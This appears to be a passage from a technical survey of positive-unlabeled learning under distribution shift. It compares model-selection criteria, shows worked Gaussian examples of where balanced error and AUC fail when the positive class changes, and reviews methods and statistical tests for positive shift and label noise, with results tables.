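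The benchmark ran 23 versions of the algorithms on this task, counting corrected versions separately. Selecting by proxy accuracy gave the more accurate model for 16 of them, and selecting by proxy AUC gave the higher AUC for 14. On a second CIFAR-10 task, selecting by proxy AUC gave the more accurate model for 13 of the 23, so neither criterion is always better for accuracy.

Proxy AUC is riskier, however. On these two tasks, selecting models by proxy AUC instead of proxy accuracy raised accuracy by about 3 points at most, but lowered it by as much as 23. The largest drop was for P³MIX-E, where the selected model ranked images well, with an AUC of 92.6, but classified every image as positive. The benchmark classifies items by whether their score is above zero, and proxy AUC doesn't measure whether zero is a sensible threshold. A model selected by proxy AUC therefore needs its threshold set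 separately.

Selecting by proxy accuracy came within 2.6 points of selecting by the oracle for every version on the first task except Holistic-PU, where it missed a model that was 81.8% accurate. Sampling error is unlikely to explain the miss, because a model that flags everything has an expected proxy accuracy of 1.0 when π is ½, while the better model's would be about 1.3. Anyone selecting a model with PU data should at least check what share of the unlabeled items the chosen model flags.

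Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *PU-Bench*, blame inconsistent data generation, experimental settings and metrics for irreproducible findings in PU learning. They test 18 methods on eight datasets under common protocols, in 2,880 evaluations.

None of these selection criteria measures whether a model's scores are accurate probabilities, which matters if the operator plans to adapt the threshold to a new prior. *Estimating Expected Calibration Error for Positive-Unlabeled Learning* (2026) introduces the first estimator of calibration error (the typical gap between predicted and actual probabilities) that works with only positive and unlabeled data.

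## When the positives themselves change: where balanced error and AUC fail too

BER and AUC withstand class prior shift because it leaves the distribution within each class unchanged. Suppose that in the two-Gaussian example the positives move from N(+1,1) to N(0,1), while the negatives stay at N(−1,1). The AUC of the same score falls from 0.921 to Φ(1/√2) ≈ 0.760, and with the cut-off at 0, BER rises from 0.159 to 0.329. Neither figure depends on the class prior, so correcting for a new prior doesn't restore them. Moving the cut-off lowers BER only to 0.309 at best.

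This example has only one feature, so no other score could do better. With many features, the new positives may differ from the negatives in ways the old score doesn't capture, and retraining can then recover much of the loss.

### New proportions of old subtypes

The positives can change as a group even if each kind of positive stays the same. Suppose a disease has severe cases, which follow N(+1,1), and mild cases, which follow N(0,1). Of every 1,000 patients at a hospital, 80 are severe cases and 20 are mild. Then local doctors start referring more mild cases, and the hospital sees 80 severe and 320 mild cases per 1,000 patients. The share of positives has risen from 10% to 40%, and p+, which is a mixture of the two kinds, has gone from 80% severe to 20% severe. This resembles class prior shift because each kind of case looks the same as before, but class prior shift would leave p+ unchanged.

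The AUC for the whole class is the average of the AUCs for the subtypes, weighted by their shares, so it falls from 0.889 to 0.792. At a cut-off of 0, the true positive rate falls from 77% to 57%.

Something similar happens with chest X-rays. Many patients with a collapsed lung (pneumothorax) already have a chest drain, a treatment that is easy to see on the X-ray. *Detecting Shortcuts in Medical Images* (2022) cites earlier results for a classifier with an AUC of 0.87 for pneumothorax overall, 0.94 for cases with drains and 0.77 for cases without. If all three figures use the same negatives, about 59% of the positives had drains, and the AUC would fall to about 0.79 in an emergency department where only 10% of the positives did. *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (2019) points out that the untreated patients are at greater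 risk, so the overall AUC overstates how well the classifier works for the patients who most need to be detected.

A different mix of subtypes can also make a classifier seem to work better for one group of patients than another. *Slicing Through Bias* (2024) found a significant gap in AUC between men and women for pneumothorax, but no significant gap once both groups had the same share of chest drains. *Aggregate Accuracy Hides Diagnosis-Specific Failure in Medical Vision-Language Models* (2026) guards against this by giving every demographic group the same mix of findings and labels.

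If the training data identify the subtypes, one solution is to treat each as its own class. The hospital's change is then an ordinary label shift with three classes, and multi-class methods for estimating class shares apply.

### A wrong estimate of π′ without a warning

Let the positives again move to N(0,1), with π′ = 0.3. A cut-off of 0 now flags 26.1% of deployment items. The flag-counting formula still uses the true positive rate from training, 84.1%, and gives

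(0.261 − 0.159) / (0.841 − 0.159) = 0.15

This is half the true share. Comparing the averages of x, as in the simplest version of TCPU, also gives 0.15, so agreement between two estimators doesn't show that they are right. The smallest-ratio method gives 0 with unlimited data, because at large x the deployment items become vanishingly rare compared with the old positives.

The flag-counting formula is a single equation, but it now has two unknowns, the share of positives and the rate at which the classifier detects them. If there are twice as many positives but TPR − FPR is half as large, the classifier flags the same number of items. In the hospital example, the formula gives a plausible-looking 27% instead of 40%.

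A confidence interval doesn't help, because it covers only sampling error, and more data would only narrow it around 0.15. *From matrix inversion to constraints* (2026), which derives tighter confidence regions for label shift, states that neither the estimate nor the region has a formal guarantee when the class-conditional distributions change.

### Learning when only the negatives stay fixed

Hammoudeh and Lowd (2020), in *Learning from Positive and Unlabeled Data with Arbitrary Positive Shift*, let the deployment positives differ from the labeled ones in any way, but require p− to stay the same. They target problems such as spam and malware, where attackers keep changing their methods while harmless items change slowly. Their approach uses labeled positives, unlabeled training items and unlabeled deployment items, and requires known values of π and π′.

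If only the negatives changed, the problem would be easy, because the old positives and the deployment items would form an ordinary PU dataset. If both classes could change arbitrarily, it would be impossible. With fixed negatives, Hammoudeh and Lowd proceed in two steps:

1. Use PU learning on the training data to estimate the probability that each unlabeled item is negative, and weight the item by that probability. By Bayes' rule, the weighted sample follows p−, so it can stand in for a sample of negatives.
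2. Train the final classifier on these stand-in negatives and the deployment items. This is PU learning with the classes swapped, since the negatives are known and the positives are hidden.

The usual PU subtraction then gives the loss on deployment positives:

π′·E′+[ℓ(g(x))] = Eu′[ℓ(g(x))] − (1 − π′)·E−[ℓ(g(x))]

Here E′+ is an average over deployment positives and Eu′ is an average over all deployment items. In the Gaussian example with π′ = 0.3, a cut-off of 0 leaves 73.9% of deployment items unflagged. Unflagged negatives make up 0.7 × 0.841 = 58.9% of all items, so the remaining 15% are missed positives, which is half of all the positives. The miss rate estimated from the old labeled positives would have been 16%.

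The basic two-step method, PU2wUU, doesn't use the old positives in the second step. A variant, PU2aPNU, uses them to estimate part of the loss on positives, which helps if some deployment positives resemble them. A third method, PURR, combines both steps in one training run by nesting one subtraction inside the other. All three take absolute values to keep estimated losses from going below zero.

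The table shows average error rates over 100 trials. For "new types added", the labeled positives covered only some of the types of positives found in deployment (for example, the digits 7 and 9 when all odd digits were positive in deployment). For "all types new", the labeled positives and the deployment positives had no type in common. The nnPU column gives the better of two versions that used deployment items. The last column is for a classifier trained on labeled deployment data.

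| Dataset | Change in positives | PU2wUU | PU2aPNU | PURR | nnPU | Labeled deployment data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | none | 11.6% | 10.0% | 10.0% | 5.5% | 2.8% |
| MNIST | new types added | 8.3% | 7.1% | 9.4% | 35.1% | 2.8% |
| MNIST | all types new | 3.1% | 3.6% | 4.0% | 30.9% | 1.1% |
| 20 Newsgroups | none | 16.7% | 14.9% | 15.4% | 14.1% | 10.5% |
| 20 Newsgroups | new types added | 15.1% | 13.5% | 17.5% | 28.8% | 10.5% |
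| 20 Newsgroups | all types new | 5.6% | 7.1% | 5.9% | 35.3% | 2.1% |
| CIFAR-10 | none | 15.5% | 14.2% | 14.1% | 12.3% | 9.8% |
| CIFAR-10 | new types added | 15.1% | 14.5% | 13.8% | 27.4% | 9.8% |
| CIFAR-10 | all types new | 11.2% | 14.9% | 14.1% | 47.5% | 7.7% |

nnPU made roughly two to ten times as many errors as the new methods when the positives changed, but was better by 0.8 to 6.1 points when they didn't. The rows with all types new use different and often easier pairs of classes, so their lower error rates don't show that a complete change is easier to handle.

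These results depend on knowing π′. Hammoudeh and Lowd suggest extracting negatives from the training data, then applying an ordinary prior estimator to them and the deployment items to estimate 1 − π′. In the Gaussian example, the smallest ratio of deployment density to negative density is 0.7, far to the left, so the method correctly gives π′ = 0.3. It requires regions where the new positives are arbitrarily rare relative to the negatives, which is the usual irreducibility condition with the classes reversed.

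In a harder test, Hammoudeh and Lowd trained on emails from a 2005 collection and tested on emails from a 2007 collection. The legitimate emails differed too, since most of the older ones came from the company Enron and most of the newer ones from a university. PU2wUU had an error rate of 25% to 29%, compared with about 41% for nnPU. They present this as evidence that their methods tolerate some change in the negatives. But a classifier trained on labeled 2007 emails had an error rate of 0.6%, so the methods were still far from producing a usable spam filter.

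### Maximizing AUC on positives no one has labeled

Kumagai, Iwata and colleagues (2024), in *AUC Maximization under Positive Distribution Shift*, use the same three samples and the same assumption about negatives, but they train for AUC and don't need π′. Write AUC′ for the AUC in deployment, and P(u′ > −) for the chance that a random deployment item outscores a random negative. The earlier identity for contaminated AUC, with θ = π′ and θ′ = 0, gives

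P(u′ > −) = π′·AUC′ + ½·(1 − π′)

Whatever π′ is, a higher P(u′ > −) means a higher AUC′. There are no labeled negatives, but an unlabeled training item is a negative with probability 1 − π and an old positive with probability π:

P(u′ > u) = (1 − π)·P(u′ > −) + π·P(u′ > +)

Rearranging gives an objective that the three samples can supply:

P(u′ > u) − π·P(u′ > +) = (1 − π)·(π′·AUC′ + ½·(1 − π′))

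For training, Kumagai and colleagues replace the count of wins with a sigmoid function, whose symmetry keeps the extra term constant. The method requires the value of π. It also requires π to be below 1 and π′ to be above 0, because otherwise the data contain no information about the new positives.

The test used only 10 labeled positives, 5,000 unlabeled training items, 5,000 deployment items and π = 0.1. The deployment positives included types absent from training. The table shows average AUC over eight runs. The "training data only" method maximizes AUC on the original PU data, and PURR received the true π′.

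| Dataset | π′ | New method | Training data only | PURR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.1 | 0.723 | 0.801 | 0.815 |
| MNIST | 0.3 | 0.902 | 0.800 | 0.914 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 0.1 | 0.787 | 0.937 | 0.920 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 0.3 | 0.960 | 0.938 | 0.961 |
| SVHN | 0.1 | 0.554 | 0.518 | 0.511 |
| SVHN | 0.3 | 0.736 | 0.518 | 0.519 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.1 | 0.727 | 0.749 | 0.434 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.3 | 0.874 | 0.750 | 0.710 |

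The method worked well at π′ = 0.3 and was far ahead of the others on SVHN and CIFAR-10. At π′ = 0.1, it had the lowest average of all ten methods on MNIST and the second lowest on Fashion-MNIST. Kumagai and colleagues report that it was the best or statistically comparable to the best in 11 of 12 settings. Since that leaves out only one setting, the 11 must include at least one of these two poor results. The eight runs varied widely, so even a large gap may not be statistically significant.

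The weakness comes from the objective, which multiplies AUC′ by (1 − π)·π′. This factor is 0.09 when both priors are 0.1, so a 10-point gain in AUC raises the objective by less than one point, a change that sampling error can easily hide.

Not every change in the positives does harm. On Fashion-MNIST, a network trained with only trousers and bags as positives still ranked shoes above upper garments, and its AUC stayed near 0.94 without adaptation.

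The method also had mixed results on two health datasets, averaged over three values of π′. In predicting which diabetic patients would return to hospital within 30 days, it reached 0.747 and PURR 0.695. In diagnosing high blood pressure, it reached 0.630 and PURR 0.643, although Kumagai and colleagues write that their method outperformed the others.

Like Hammoudeh and Lowd's method, this one treats whatever is new in the deployment data as positive. If a company installs new software that produces unfamiliar but harmless network traffic, both methods will learn to rank that traffic as malicious.

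### Label errors that depend on the item

BER and AUC can also lose their advantage when the labels are wrong more often for some items than for others. The earlier identities for contaminated labels assume that mislabeled items are a random sample of their class. Menon, van Rooyen and Natarajan (2016), in *Learning from Binary Labels with Instance-Dependent Corruption*, drop that assumption. Suppose that an annotator gives an item x the wrong label with probability f(x), which is below ½ and doesn't depend on the item's true class. If the item's true posterior is η, the probability that it gets a positive label is

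f(x) + (1 − 2f(x))·η

The posterior on the contaminated data is above ½ exactly when the clean posterior η is above ½, so the best classifier for accuracy stays the same. But the best classifier for BER changes unless π = ½. With π = 0.1, the best classifier for BER on clean data flags items with η above 0.1. On the contaminated data, the equivalent threshold is 0.14 for items with a label error rate of 5% and 0.34 for items with a label error rate of 30%, so no single threshold works for both.

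The best ranking for AUC can change too. An item with a posterior of 0.3 and a label error rate of 40% gets a positive label 46% of the time. One with a posterior of 0.4 and a label error rate of 5% gets a positive label 41% of the time, so the contaminated data put the two in the wrong order.

Menon and colleagues prove that errors preserve the order if they are most common for items with posteriors near ½ and become rarer toward both extremes, as when annotators struggle mainly with borderline cases. The error rates may differ between the classes, provided that the rate for positives minus the rate for negatives never rises with the score. A classifier that approaches the best AUC on the contaminated labels then also approaches the best true AUC.

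In one-sample PU data, the only label errors are positives without labels. The probability that an example is labeled is its posterior times the chance that a positive with its features gets a label. If doctors diagnose clear cases more often than doubtful ones, ranking patients by their probability of diagnosis also ranks them by their probability of being sick. But suppose one group of patients has a posterior of 0.8 and rarely sees a doctor, so only 20% of its sick members are diagnosed. Another group has a posterior of 0.4, and 60% of its sick members are diagnosed. Diagnoses are then more common in the second group (24% against 16%), so a model trained on them will rank the second group above the first, although patients in the first are more likely to be sick.

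### Testing whether the assumption holds

Many tests for "label shift", including the one by Lipton and colleagues, assume without checking that the class-conditional distributions are fixed. *Semi-Supervised Hypothesis Testing by Betting on Predictions* (2026) likewise attributes a change in the inputs to the class shares only under this assumption.

*Quantification Under Prior Probability Shift* (Vaz, Izbicki and Stern, 2018) tests the assumption that only the class prior has changed. If it holds, the deployment scores must be a mixture of the training scores of the positives and negatives. The test finds the best-fitting mixture, measures the remaining gap and uses simulation to check whether chance could produce a gap that large.

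In the Gaussian example with positives at N(0,1) and π′ = 0.3, estimating π′ from the share of items flagged at cut-offs of −1, 0 and 1 gives 0.21, 0.15 and 0.09. Under class prior shift, all three estimates would agree. Yet the flagged share predicted by the best-fitting mixture differs from the observed share by at most 3.1 percentage points at any cut-off, about twice the standard error of a share measured on 1,000 items. A small batch can therefore pass the test even when the estimate of π′ is half the true value.

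Without labeled negatives, the length left over after TCPU's fit provides a similar check.

Some failures pass both checks. Suppose 30% of deployment items are positive, but half of those positives now look exactly like negatives. The unlabeled data then have the same distribution as under a pure class prior shift with π′ = 0.15, so no test on them can distinguish the two cases. Vaz and colleagues give another example, in which the deployment negatives look just like the old positives.

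*The Label Complexity of Useful Class-Conditional Prediction Sets under Distribution Shift* (Han, Qu and colleagues, 2026) proves a general version of this limit. If the shift can take any form, even unlimited unlabeled deployment data don't determine how the scores are distributed within each class. The paper's remedy is to label some deployment items. With two classes, its procedure needs at least 42 labeled items per class to set a threshold for each that covers at least 90% of that class, with 95% confidence for both. If 1% of items are positive, finding 42 positives by random labeling takes about 4,200 labels.

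Other tests also use deployment labels. *A unified framework for dataset shift diagnostics* (2022) tests separately for changes in the class shares and in the class-conditional distributions. *Anytime-Valid Confirmation of Label-Shift Corrections* (2026) checks a proposed correction against labeled outcomes as they arrive. This can confirm that the correction fits the data, but it doesn't measure the size of the shift. *Survival Inference with Label-Shifted, Label-Censored Source Data and Unlabeled Target Data* (2025) introduces a bootstrap test of the label shift assumption and applies it to patient data with known outcomes. The paper presents the resulting p-value of 0.104 as support for the assumption, but the support is weak because a test with too little data can also fail to reject a false assumption.

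For a single classifier, a modest number of labels can reveal a large change. In the Gaussian example, the true positive rate at a cut-off of 0 falls from 84% to 50%. With 50 labeled deployment positives, the standard error is about 7 points, so the fall would be obvious. But reviewers would not detect it if they checked only the items the classifier flags, because they would never see the positives it has started to miss.
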